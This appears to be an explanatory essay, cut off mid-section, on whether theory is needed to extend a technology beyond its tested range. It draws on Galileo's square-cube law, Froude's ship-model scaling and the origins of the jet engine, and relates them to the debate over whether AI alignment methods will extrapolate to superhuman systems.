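# Theory as the means of extending a technology beyond its tested range, and whether AI alignment needs it

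## The claim and the terms it uses

Engineers learn much of what they know by building something, watching how it holds up, and changing the next one a little. This works as long as the next design resembles the last. When a design is much larger, faster or more heavily loaded than anything before it, past results may no longer be a guide, and the builder needs another reason to expect success. A common view is that theory provides that reason, because somebody who knows why a machine behaves as it does can work out how it will behave in untried conditions. Jet engines, long suspension bridges and supersonic aircraft are the standard examples. The same view appears in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers hold that nobody can safely build systems more capable than people without a theory of how such systems work, while others expect experiment and gradual improvement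 to be enough.

### Inside and outside experience

The *tested range* of a design or method is the set of conditions (size, speed, load, capability) under which people have tried it and observed the results. If a carpenter has built a few dozen garden decks on joists spanning two to four metres, all carrying furniture and the occasional party, those spans and loads are the carpenter's tested range. A new deck with three-metre joists and similar loads falls inside that range, even though nobody has built that particular deck.

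A *fitted rule* is a rule of thumb or formula that summarises past results without explaining what causes them. The carpenter may have noticed that joists whose depth is a twentieth of their span never sag much. This rule is useful, but it doesn't explain why wood bends, so the carpenter can't tell from it where it will stop working.

An *extrapolation* is a prediction about conditions outside the tested range. If the carpenter uses the same proportion for the floor of a hall twelve metres wide, that is clearly an extrapolation. Extrapolation is easier to miss when a design leaves the tested range in a dimension nobody was tracking. This can happen when a customer puts a hot tub on a three-metre deck, because the load is new even though the span is familiar.

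Shipbuilding shows the same thing. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* recounts how people improved the shapes of their ships for millennia from experience alone. The Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, date only from the 19th century. Experience had been enough for ships under sail, but shipbuilders needed theory once engines took ships to speeds that experience did not cover.

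### AI training, alignment and superhuman AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training one: the architecture (which operations, in which order), the data, the task (a score for how badly the network is doing) and a learning rule. The parameters start at random values, and the learning rule repeatedly nudges each of them in the direction that lowers the score. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Since the next word can't be known for certain, the model learns to give a probability to every possible word, as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, explains in a conversation with James Manyika of Google (*Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Afterwards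 people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answers they liked more probable. When the answers are computer programs or mathematical proofs, a machine can check them instead. Nobody writes the behaviour in by hand, which is why the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls its chapter on the subject *Grown, Not Crafted*.

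A trained network is itself an elaborate fitted rule. LeCun says as much of networks that scientists train to make physical predictions, which can be accurate and fast without explaining anything. The methods used to train networks are also largely fitted rules. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is on its way, but they concede that practitioners still use methods found mostly by trial and error and that theory has little part in their daily work. Researchers know the learning rule exactly and can record every parameter at every step, but the number of parts and the way they interact defeat analysis.

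*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from ability, since a system can be very good at planning and still plan for the wrong thing. *Superhuman AI* means AI that exceeds the best people at most intellectual work, including judging its own outputs. Beating people at one task is not enough; LeCun points out that a thirty-dollar gadget can beat most of us at chess. Developers have tried their alignment methods on existing systems, so those systems are the tested range, and any claim about how the same methods will perform on superhuman AI is an extrapolation.

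### How strong is the claim?

People who defend or attack the idea that theory extends a technology often leave unclear which of these they have in mind:

- Theory is necessary. Nobody can go far beyond the tested range with justified confidence unless a theory covers the new conditions.
- Theory makes the step much safer and cheaper. Trial and error might get there too, at the price of more failures along the way.
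- Theory is one useful source of confidence among several, next to scale models, gradual steps, generous safety margins and close monitoring.

The strong version claims that theory is necessary for going beyond the tested range "with justified confidence," so a lucky success there is not a counterexample. A counterexample would be a field in which people without a theory repeatedly made correct predictions about what would happen well outside their experience. Testing the middle version means comparing what progress required with and without theory. The weak version is almost certainly true, but it settles little, because a company with no theory of its product can accept it and point to its other sources of confidence.

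Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents, comes close to the strong version for AI. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Petillo that a foundational theory is "the key" in almost any scenario. She argues that somebody will be able to build dangerous superintelligent AI, so the world will need aligned systems strong enough to defend against it, and harmless but weak systems won't be enough. The stronger systems would have to model the world and plan better than people do, which is far outside the examples of human behaviour that language models train on. She calls it "extremely unclear" whether present algorithms would stay aligned that far out. Her argument gives reason not to assume that they would, but it doesn't prove that they would fail.

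Simon and colleagues mostly argue for the middle version. They want theory to replace some of the trial and error in designing and training models, so that a fixed budget yields better performance, and to give safety work firmer foundations. Most engineers would probably describe their own trade as the weak version does. An essay on AI alignment, *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, describes normal engineering as a balance of theory and experiment, but suggests that superintelligent AI may be different because developers do not get to test their solutions in advance. If that is right, the weak version can lead to the strong one in a particular case, because theory may be the only source of confidence left when the usual others are unavailable.

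### What counts as theory

The word "theory" covers at least three different things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

Some people use "theory" to mean theorems, which are results that follow with certainty from stated assumptions. Machine learning has theorems for some of its older methods. Kosoy's example is the support vector machine, which sorts examples into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. She calls its mathematical theory "basically solved". A theorem can cover dangers nobody has thought of, as long as they fall within its assumptions, but somebody still has to check that those assumptions describe the real system. A theorem may also be true but of little help. Simon and colleagues note that the classical guarantees work well for simple learning systems, but that neural networks learn, and handle new data, better than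 those guarantees can explain.

Physicists and engineers more often use "theory" to mean an approximate quantitative model of causes. LeCun uses the example of the ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* its amount, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law ignores the positions and speeds of individual molecules. Part of it began as a rule fitted to measurements, when Robert Boyle found that pressure times volume stays the same at a fixed temperature. Physicists later derived the law from the motion of molecules, and the derivation revealed an assumption, which LeCun states as molecules rarely bumping into each other. So the law should fail in a gas compressed until its molecules crowd together. Someone with only Boyle's measurements can use the same formula within the tested range, but can't tell where beyond it the formula will fail.

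Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of this kind for neural networks. They call it "learning mechanics" and want it to predict average behaviour closely rather than prove worst-case bounds. They also insist that every such theory has a regime of applicability, outside which it breaks down. A theory is useful for extrapolation when this regime extends beyond the tested range. The danger is that its users misjudge how far the regime extends. They may have missed an *omitted effect*, a cause left out of the theory because it was negligible in every case they had seen, but which may turn out to be decisive in the new one.

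Informal causal understanding also allows extrapolation. An electrician knows that current heats a wire, that a thin wire heats more, and that a coiled cable cannot shed the heat. The electrician can therefore warn a customer against running a large heater from a thin extension lead still wound on its reel, without doing any calculations or having seen anyone try it. Programmers similarly write code for new problems every day without proving theorems about it. But this kind of understanding gives few numbers and no clear sign of how far it can be trusted.

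For extending a technology, the important thing is an account of causes from which people can derive what will happen in untried conditions. Approximate models provide this, and the engineering cases depend on them. Theorems provide it where their assumptions hold, and a few alignment programmes aim for theorems. Informal understanding sometimes provides it too. The hardest disagreement about AI is whether informal understanding, combined with plenty of experiments, can do what approximate models did for engineers. Showing that nobody will ever prove an AI system safe would therefore rebut only the claim that alignment needs a proof.

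### The alchemy exchange

The best-known public argument about theory in machine learning took place in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht had won a test-of-time award for an older paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, to say that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but added that they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Because AI was entering health care and public debate, he wanted society to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

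LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook at the time, answered the next day. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that in the history of technology the artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He said the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and he also listed radio and the computer. He explained that theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge. He compared keeping to methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys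 under the street light while knowing that they are somewhere else.

Rahimi conceded much of the position that LeCun was attacking. "I don't think the problem is one of theory," he wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts know by intuition. LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, just as no general formula solves the Navier-Stokes equations or the motion of three bodies under gravity. The comparison is a better argument against theorems than against theory, since engineers routinely use approximations to calculate flows from the Navier-Stokes equations.

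Within days the speakers, Rahimi and Recht (2017), published a clarification, *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They wrote that rigour meant above all better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and only then more mathematics. They wanted "because it worked" to be a justification of last resort. In the spring of 2018, Hutson reported in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators had followed up with a paper documenting cases and remedies. By then the two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests.

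### Two questions in one

The exchange conflates whether a first working device needs theory with whether people need theory to extend a working device far beyond their experience. LeCun's list is about first devices, and he is largely right about those, with some exceptions. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, which otherwise tends to support his view, gives the example of satellite navigation, where positions would drift by about seven miles a day if engineers did not correct for general relativity. The list also contains only successes. The alchemists who tried to make gold tinkered without theory too, and they continued for centuries because they had no way of knowing that their methods would never work.

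The list does not cover how technologies were extended. For example, it places the telescope before optics but leaves out how people designed the large telescopes that came later. Simon and colleagues add to LeCun's example of the aeroplane: trial and error produced aeroplanes, the aeroplanes prompted a theory of flight, and the theory then made better aircraft possible. One can accept LeCun's order of events and still think that theory is what advances a technology after that. But this history supports only the middle version of the claim, because without the theory people might still have built aircraft that were only somewhat worse.

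In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht observed that machine learning practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual learning rule can train it. If someone then swaps in a rule that fits the training data faster, the network may do worse on new data. The know-how was fitted to one combination of design and learning rule, and a modest change was enough to take it outside its tested range. The example is small and doesn't show that a theory would have helped, but it does show how narrow such know-how can be.

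*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a comment on the dispute, defends the search that LeCun mocked. If the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is good and extend the lit area from there. LeCun's advice is sound for the people he had in mind, who want their keys today.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since applied the charge of alchemy to AI companies' alignment work, in a chapter of their book's companion titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. Language models work, and their builders developed them without much theory, as LeCun's history would suggest. The remaining dispute is whether methods that developers found by trial and error on today's systems will extend to systems that can outthink the people testing them.

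## Why proportions fail at new sizes, and what makes a scale model valid

A design that works at one size can fail when every part is enlarged in proportion. Galileo Galilei explained why in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue that opens with talk of the shipyard at Venice. An old workman has told the speakers that a big vessel needs larger scaffolding and bracing at its launch than a small one, because it might otherwise break under its own weight, and that many devices that work when small do not work when large. Sagredo, one of the speakers, thinks this is a popular error. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and a large triangle has the same properties as a small one, so a large machine with the same proportions should be just as strong. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, agrees with the workman and tells Sagredo that "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness" (English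 text from Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*).

The workman was right, although Sagredo had the more elaborate theory. Sagredo reasoned from pure geometry, which leaves out weight. Salviati answered with a better theory, which explained how strength and weight change with size.

### The square-cube law

Suppose an engineer multiplies every length in a structure by *k* and keeps the material the same. The weight grows with the volume, by a factor of *k*³, but the cross-sections that carry it grow by a factor of only *k*², because they are areas. Stress is force divided by area, so the stress from the structure's own weight grows by a factor of *k*³/*k*² = *k*. For *k* = 10, the structure weighs 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the area to carry the load, so each square centimetre bears ten times as much weight. Engineers call this the square-cube law.

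Take a squat stone pillar that uses 4% of its crushing strength to hold itself up, and enlarge it without changing its proportions:

| Scale *k* | Weight | Load-bearing area | Strength used by own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 40% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 400 | 80% |
| 30 | 27,000 | 900 | 120% |

A mason who built pillars at every size up to twenty times the original would have seen them all stand. The stress rises steadily with size, but a pillar that uses 80% of its strength looks as firm as one that uses 4%. The rule of proportion therefore appears to work until *k* reaches 25, when it fails. Someone who understands the cause can calculate that limit from the density of the stone and the crushing strength of a small sample, before building any large pillar.

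Galileo's example is a wooden rod that sticks out horizontally from a wall. If the rod is a hundred times as long as it is broad, it can just support its own weight at exactly one size. Larger rods of the same shape break, and smaller ones can carry extra weight. When every dimension is multiplied by *k*, the turning effect of the weight grows by *k*⁴ (*k*³ for the weight and *k* for its distance from the wall), while the rod's resistance to bending grows by only *k*³. So if the garden-deck carpenter copies the proportions of a three-metre joist for a twelve-metre hall, the new joists' own weight will stress them four times as much.

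Salviati says the limit applies only when the material and proportions stay the same. An oak two hundred cubits high could not hold up branches that spread like an ordinary oak's, and a giant ten times as tall as a man would need much thicker bones. To build larger, a builder can likewise thicken the parts or switch to a stronger material.

The law also makes small models misleading. A tenth-scale model of a bridge, made from the same steel, bears only a tenth of the stress from its own weight, so it may stand even if the bridge would fall. The engineer James Thomson worked out the remedy in 1875, as Sterrett explains in *Physically Similar Systems*, a history of the theory behind scale models. Structures of the same shape and material bear equal stresses when the loads on them are proportional to the squares of their lengths. The total load on the model should therefore be a hundredth of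 the bridge's weight. The model weighs only a thousandth as much as the bridge, so the experimenter hangs weights on it until the total is ten times its own weight.

### Dimensionless ratios

Thomson's rule covers one kind of behaviour. A more general method uses *dimensionless ratios*, whose units cancel, so they are the same in feet or metres. Examples are the rod's length divided by its breadth and an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound.

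Hanche-Olsen (2004) uses a pendulum to show how much follows from units alone. The time *t* of a swing may depend on the length *λ* of the pendulum, on gravity *g* and on the angle *θ* of the widest swing. The only way to make a time out of a length and *g* (in metres per second squared) is √(*λ*/*g*), so

*t* = *f*(*θ*) √(*λ*/*g*),

where *f* is some function that units cannot settle. The mass of the bob can't appear in the formula, because nothing else in the list contains kilograms to cancel it.

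Galileo's speakers already used this kind of relation to learn about a large object from a small one. In a passage that Sterrett quotes, Sagredo wants to find the length of a hanging string whose top is out of sight. It swings 20 times while a string one braccio long (roughly an arm's length) swings 240 times. Each swing of the long string takes 12 times as long, so the string measures 12² = 144 braccia. Sagredo doesn't need to know the strength of gravity or the function *f*, since both are the same for the two pendulums if they swing through the same angle. The old workman was therefore too pessimistic about arguing from the small to the large, which can work if one knows which ratio stays fixed.

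The physicist Edgar Buckingham set out the general case in 1914. Under his pi theorem, a complete relation among *n* physical quantities can be rewritten as a relation among fewer dimensionless ratios, which he wrote as Π. The number of ratios is *n* minus the number of independent basic units, such as the metre, the second and the kilogram. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, A. Vaschy (1892) and D. Riabouchinsky (1911) found earlier versions of the theorem.

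For ships of one shape, the resistance *R* depends on the speed *v*, the length *L*, gravity *g*, the density *ρ* of the water and its viscosity *μ*, which measures how strongly layers of water drag on each other. These six quantities involve three basic units, so three ratios are enough:

*R* / (*ρv*²*L*²) = *F*( *v*/√(*gL*), *ρvL*/*μ* )

The left-hand side is the resistance in dimensionless form. The first ratio on the right is the *Froude number*. It compares the motion of the water with the pull of gravity, and it governs waves, because a wave is water lifted against gravity. The second is the *Reynolds number*, which compares the water's motion with its viscosity and governs friction. Testing ten values of each of the five original causes, in every combination, would take 100,000 runs, but doing the same with the two ratios takes only 100.

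Nobody has a formula for *F*, but it is the same function for a model and for a full-size ship of the same shape. If the two have equal Froude numbers and equal Reynolds numbers, their dimensionless resistances must also be equal, and the experimenter can calculate the force on the ship from the force on the model. *Similarity* means that a small model and the full-size object behave alike because the dimensionless ratios that govern them are equal. LeCun was right that no general formula solves the equations of fluid flow, but similarity lets experimenters do without one, because they need theory only to identify the ratios and can measure *F* by experiment. Sterrett recounts that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand recommended similarity in 1847 for cases in which nobody could calculate the movement of either system.

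The method works only if the list of causes is complete. If someone leaves viscosity off the list of causes of a ship's resistance, the algebra still yields an equation, with one ratio fewer and no sign that anything is wrong. Choosing the list takes knowledge of causes, which can't be derived from units. Even having "the same shape" is a demanding condition. Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* counts surface roughness among the lengths that have to shrink in proportion, so a model at one twenty-fifth scale should be twenty-five times smoother than the ship.

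### Froude's ship models

Early shipbuilders relied on experience and judged hull shapes by the look and feel of a small wooden model, according to a 1907 U.S. Naval Institute account of the US Navy's model basin. Some of their rules had less evidence behind them. In the late 1500s, the English shipbuilder Mathew Baker circulated a drawing of a warship's hull overlaid with a fish that had a cod's head and a mackerel's tail. Ferreiro and Pollara explain in *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line* that people widely accepted the idea that hulls should follow such natural patterns, though no experiment supported it.

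By the 19th century some naval architects were testing ship models in water. John Scott Russell tested many, but Sterrett reports that he found them no help in determining how large ships behave.

A worked example shows why he had reason for doubt. A 100-metre ship moving at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of 10/√(9.81 × 100), or about 0.32. A 4-metre model is 25 times shorter. To have the same Froude number, its speed must be lower by a factor of √25, or 5, which makes it 2 metres per second. The model then produces a scaled-down version of the ship's wave pattern. But its Reynolds number is 125 times too low, because its speed is 5 times lower and its length 25 times lower. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second (900 kilometres per hour), and its Froude number would then be 125 times too high. No model in ordinary water can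 match both numbers unless it is as long as the ship.

The English engineer William Froude gave up on matching both. He observed that hulls of the same shape make similar wave patterns at "corresponding speeds", which are proportional to the square root of length. As Molland and Wilson recount in *The Development of Hydrodynamics*, he then divided the total resistance into skin friction and a remainder that comes mainly from making waves. At corresponding speeds, this remainder grows with the cube of the length, which engineers came to call the law of comparison. This follows from the equation above, because at equal Froude numbers wave resistance grows as *v*²*L*² and *v*² grows as *L*. The split is an approximation. It assumes that *F* is the sum of a part that depends only on the Froude number and a part that depends only on the Reynolds number, which the pi theorem does not guarantee.

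Froude measured friction separately by drawing thin flat planes edgeways through water, which kept other sources of resistance small. The planes were about 19 inches wide and from 2 to 50 feet long, with surfaces of varnish, paraffin, tinfoil, calico or sand. According to his *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty*, friction on the varnished planes grew slightly more slowly than the square of the speed at all but the shortest length. At 600 feet per minute (3 metres per second), the varnished surface met an average resistance of 0.41 pounds per square foot over a length of 2 feet, but 0.25 over 50 feet. Froude explained that a moving surface drags a current along, so its rear part rubs against water that is already moving the same way. Over 50 feet, medium sand met roughly twice the resistance of varnish.

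Ships were much longer than 50 feet, so this was an extrapolation too, and Froude admitted that the law behind the decrease with length had "yet to be discovered". He therefore considered two extremes, one in which friction per square foot stopped falling after 50 feet and one in which it kept falling at the same rate for the whole length of the ship. The truth had to lie between them, and he judged that the total for a 300-foot surface did not differ very much between the two. With his figures for varnish, the average is 0.23 pounds per square foot if friction stops falling after 50 feet.

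His procedure for predicting a ship's resistance had four steps:

1. Tow the model at the corresponding speed and measure its total resistance.
2. Calculate the model's friction from the plank experiments and subtract it.
3. Multiply the remainder by the cube of the scale.
4. Calculate the ship's friction from the plank experiments and add it.

Suppose the 4-metre model meets a resistance of 30 newtons at 2 metres per second, of which 16 are friction. (These two numbers are invented, but realistic.) The other 14 newtons scale up to 14 × 25³, or about 219,000 newtons, for the ship. Extending Froude's varnish figures to the ship's length and speed gives friction of about 9,200 times the model's, or 147,000 newtons. The total is 366,000 newtons. Someone who multiplied all 30 newtons by 25³ would get 469,000, which is 28% more, and might order a much larger engine than the ship needs.

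In 1867, Froude towed models of two hull shapes, *Swan* and *Raven*, behind a steam launch on the River Dart. The Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models* describes his main aim as finding out how to scale up results from models. Wind and waves disturbed the measurements, so he obtained £2,000 from the Admiralty for an indoor tank. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *William Froude, the Father of Hydrodynamics* gives the tank's length as 85 metres and its date as 1872. The first model he tested there was of HMS *Greyhound*, a naval sloop.

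The *Greyhound* model was at one-sixteenth scale, so 12 knots for the ship corresponded to 3 knots for the model, and Froude had to multiply the model's wave resistance by 16³ = 4,096. The model's Reynolds number was 64 times too low. The Admiralty then had a larger vessel tow the real *Greyhound* so that Froude could compare the measured resistance with his prediction. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* reports that the two agreed "very closely". Molland and Wilson more cautiously report a substantial level of agreement.

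The trial tested only one ship, and because it measured only the total pull, errors in the two parts could have cancelled. Still, Froude had predicted the behaviour of a ship sixteen times the length of his model, and the prediction was accurate enough for the Admiralty and later the US Navy to adopt his method. Engineers kept making such checks at full size. In the 1950s they drove an old paddle steamer, the *Lucy Ashton*, with jet engines to measure its resistance, and Bensow, Hogström and Ponkratov have since used those measurements, along with measurements from models, to study computer predictions.

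Comparing Russell with Froude helps in assessing the claim that theory extends a technology. Both tested small models in water, but Russell learned nothing about large ships from his. Froude could make predictions from his models because he had a reason to choose one towing speed over another and a reason to treat friction separately. Froude did not originate all of the theory. Ferdinand Reech, a French engineering professor working from Newton, had published rules in 1852 for relating the speeds of ships of different sizes. The history favours the middle version of the claim over the strong one, because navies could have kept learning from full-size ships, at far greater expense.

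### Overlooked ratios

An experimenter who knows the causes can tell which quantities to match and which small tests are worth running. But even a careful, repeatable model test can mislead if the experimenter has missed a ratio that governs the full-size object. This happened several times with ship models, and the same danger exists for wind-tunnel models of bridges and for small AI models used as stand-ins for large ones.

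On Froude's planks, tinfoil met clearly less resistance than varnish over 2 feet (0.30 pounds per square foot against 0.41), but the two were almost equal over 50 feet. Froude thought this very remarkable and could only partly explain it. Osborne Reynolds published his experiments on fluid flow about a decade later, in 1883. Water can slide past a surface in smooth layers (laminar flow) or break up into eddies (turbulent flow), and the Reynolds number largely determines which happens. When the naval architect Lackenby plotted Froude's data against the Reynolds number in 1937, he found that part of the flow had been laminar or in transition to turbulence.

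The flow along a large ship is almost entirely turbulent, while part of the flow along a small model may be laminar, which produces less friction. An experimenter who assumes that the model's flow is all turbulent subtracts too much friction from the model's resistance, scales up a remainder that is too small, and predicts too little resistance for the ship. Tests by Allan and Conn in the late 1940s confirmed the problem. Molland and Wilson report that since about that time experimenters have deliberately made the flow turbulent on all their models. The error comes from an effect that is present on the small model and mostly absent on the ship, whereas in Galileo's pillar an effect that was negligible at small size became decisive at large size.

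A fast propeller can lower the pressure in the water enough to turn some of it to vapour. Engineers call this cavitation, and it makes the propeller lose thrust. Whether it happens depends on the surrounding pressure divided by the pressure changes that the blades cause, which grow with the square of the speed. For a model at a fifth of the ship's speed, those changes are 25 times smaller, but the atmosphere presses as hard on an open tank as on the sea. A model propeller can therefore run perfectly even though the full-size one will cavitate. Charles Parsons met the problem in the 1890s with his steam-turbine vessel *Turbinia*, when designers still chose blade area from the thrust alone. By the 1930s researchers were studying cavitation in special tunnels where they could lower the pressure as well as the speed.

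Froude derived his scaling of wave resistance from theory but fitted his friction figures to tests on planks, and the friction figures held up less well. By the 1950s, Molland and Wilson write, ships had become so large and fast that these figures were causing significant errors in predictions of engine power. In 1957 the International Towing Tank Conference, which brings together the operators of model tanks, adopted a new friction formula based on the Reynolds number. Engineers also began to use correlation factors, which correct for the remaining differences between model predictions and full-size ships. They still use Froude's basic procedure of scaling the wave resistance and calculating the friction separately.

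In 1927 an engineer named Telfer proposed a way to avoid the split. An experimenter tests models of the same shape but different sizes, plots how the resistance changes, and extends the trend to the full-size ship. Molland and Wilson consider the method sound and useful for research, but too expensive for routine work. A trend across several sizes can reveal an effect of scale that would not be visible in tests of a single model. But it will not show an effect that appears only above the size of the largest model.

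## The jet engine: theory shows a limit before it is reached

Aeroplanes of the 1920s and 1930s flew faster and higher almost every year, nearly all of them with a piston engine turning a propeller. While these aircraft were still improving, a few engineers concluded by calculation that this arrangement could not work at much greater speeds and heights. Extrapolating from past progress would not have revealed this limit.

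The historian Edward Constant called this kind of conclusion a *presumptive anomaly* in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He adapted an idea from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science, who held that scientists give up an established theory after they run into anomalies, observations it can't explain. Constant argued that in technology the anomaly need not have happened yet. Science only has to give engineers reason to believe that the working technology will fail or do badly under some future conditions, or that a radically different one will do much better. The mason with the stone pillars would have found a presumptive anomaly if he had calculated their limit while they were all still standing.

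### Propeller tips and thin air

Constant built his account on two limits. One concerns the propeller, whose tips move faster than the aeroplane because they circle while they travel forward. If a propeller three metres across turns 25 times a second, its tips circle at 236 metres per second. On an aeroplane flying at 250 miles per hour (112 metres per second), the tips' total speed is √(236² + 112²), or 261 metres per second. At 500 miles per hour, it is 325. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at high altitude, and near that speed air flows differently around a blade, which then loses thrust and meets much more drag. Slowing the propeller helps only up to a point, because the faster the aeroplane flies, the more slowly the tips must circle to stay below that speed. The limit was not absolute, since engineers have since designed swept, many-bladed propellers that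 stay efficient up to about eight-tenths of the speed of sound.

The other limit concerns height. Designers wanted to fly high because thin air offers less resistance. M. L. Bramson, a British consulting engineer, calculated the effect in a 1935 report, which appears in the Engineering Case Library's *"This Must Be Done!" (B)*. At 69,000 feet (21 kilometres) the air is one-sixteenth as dense as at sea level. Drag depends on density times the square of speed, so an aeroplane that cruises most economically at 125 miles per hour near the ground would meet the same drag at 500 miles per hour at that height.

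Flying against the same drag at four times the speed takes four times the power. But at 69,000 feet a piston engine draws in only a sixteenth of the oxygen per stroke that it does at sea level and gives roughly a sixteenth of the power, so it falls short by a factor of about 64. A supercharger, a pump that compresses the air before it enters the engine, can make up part of the difference. Bramson concluded that a supercharger large enough for that height would itself use too much power, and that the propeller would have to be too big to be practical.

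### Why early gas turbines hardly worked

The alternative was the gas turbine. In a jet engine it works as follows:

1. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, which also heats it.
2. Fuel burns in the compressed air at a steady pressure. The gas becomes much hotter and takes up more room.
3. The hot gas blows through a turbine, a wheel of blades on the same shaft as the compressor, and gives up enough energy to keep the compressor turning.
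4. The gas still has pressure left. It expands through a nozzle and leaves faster than it came in, which pushes the aeroplane forward.

According to Crang's *A Short History of the Gas Turbine*, inventors had patented most of the basic ideas behind the gas turbine about a century earlier, and it had been workable, but not economic, for almost as long as the steam turbine. It was uneconomic because the compressor consumes most of the power the turbine produces.

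A worked example shows how severe this is. The energy that each kilogram of air takes up or gives off is roughly proportional to its change in temperature, so temperature changes can be used to compare energies. If a compressor without losses raises the pressure of air by a factor of *r*, the absolute temperature rises by a factor of *r*^0.286. A turbine without losses lowers the temperature by the same factor when the pressure falls back. For *r* = 4 the factor is 1.486, so air that enters at 288 K (15 °C) warms by 140 K in the compressor. If the gas reaches the turbine at 1,050 K, roughly what the blade metals of the 1930s allowed, it cools by 343 K as it returns to the original pressure.

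In an ideal engine, the turbine delivers 343 K of work and the compressor needs only 140 K. Real components waste energy. If each is 60% efficient, the compressor needs 140/0.6 = 233 K and the turbine delivers 0.6 × 343 = 206 K, which is too little to drive the compressor. Burning more fuel to make up the difference would melt or weaken the blades.

| Efficiency of each component | Turbine delivers | Compressor needs | Left over |
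|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 206 K | 233 K | −27 K |
| 64% | 220 K | 219 K | 1 K |
| 70% | 240 K | 200 K | 40 K |
| 80% | 274 K | 175 K | 99 K |
| 90% | 309 K | 156 K | 153 K |

An engine whose compressor and turbine are both less than about 64% efficient produces no useful output. An inventor who improved both from 50% to 60% would still have had an engine that stopped as soon as the starting motor disengaged. Above the threshold, going from 70% to 80% multiplies the useful output by two and a half. Trial and error does poorly on problems like this because most of the improvements come before there is any useful output. Someone who can do the calculation knows in advance how efficient the parts must be.

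### Griffith's blades

In 1926, Alan Arnold Griffith, a scientist at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, explained why the parts had performed so badly. According to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, he showed that the blades of existing machines ran stalled. Air broke away from their surfaces, as it does from a wing tilted too steeply, and lost its energy in eddies. He proposed shaping each blade as an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing, so that the air would follow its surface.

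Griffith's unpublished report, *An Aerodynamic Theory of Turbine Design*, gave formulas for the efficiency of compressors and turbines. According to Howell's *Griffith's early ideas on turbomachinery aerodynamics* (1976), Griffith believed well-designed blades could exceed 90% efficiency. Howell adds that, with the materials of 1926, the gas turbine needed very high efficiencies to match the piston engine's fuel consumption. Before the end of the decade, other researchers tested rows of aerofoils in a wind tunnel and then aerofoil turbine blades.

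Here theory did what the strong and middle versions of the claim require. A rule fitted to past turbines would have predicted that new ones would also perform poorly. Griffith had identified a cause of the poor results, so he could work out what would happen if designers removed it.

Griffith did not propose a jet, however. He wanted the turbine to drive a propeller, which would have left the problem of the tips unsolved. Although his theory of blades was good, he also made a bad choice of engine, a complicated design with many independent wheels turning in opposite directions. Nobody built one until 1939. In Cohen and Knell's *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (1996), the turbomachinery specialist N. A. Cumpsty judges that engine a failure that held back more practical designs.

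### Whittle's calculations

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft. The Churchill Archives Centre (2025) describes it as a study of flight at greater heights and speeds that looked at rockets and gas turbines. About eighteen months later he thought of using the gas turbine itself to produce a jet, and he applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry turned the idea down, saying the practical difficulties of any gas turbine were too great.

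A long record of failures supported the Ministry's view, but Whittle thought people were inferring too much from it. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), he complained of "a curious tendency to take it for granted" that the usual low efficiencies were inevitable. He was convinced that designers could avoid many of the losses, and he gave three reasons why a gas turbine was better suited to an aircraft than to a factory.

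- Air is cold at great heights, so it takes less work to compress. In the example above, lowering the inlet temperature from 288 K to 220 K cuts the work needed by the 60% compressor from 233 K to 178 K. The turbine's 206 K is now enough, with 28 K to spare.
- The aeroplane's forward speed rams air into the intake and does part of the compressing with little loss.
- The turbine has to extract only enough energy to run the compressor. The rest of the expansion takes place in the nozzle, which wastes much less.

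Whittle approached several firms in 1930 without success, and later let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee. In 1935, while he was studying engineering at Cambridge, two former officers persuaded him to try again. Possible investors asked for an independent opinion. There was no engine or even an engineering drawing to examine, so Bramson checked the calculations line by line.

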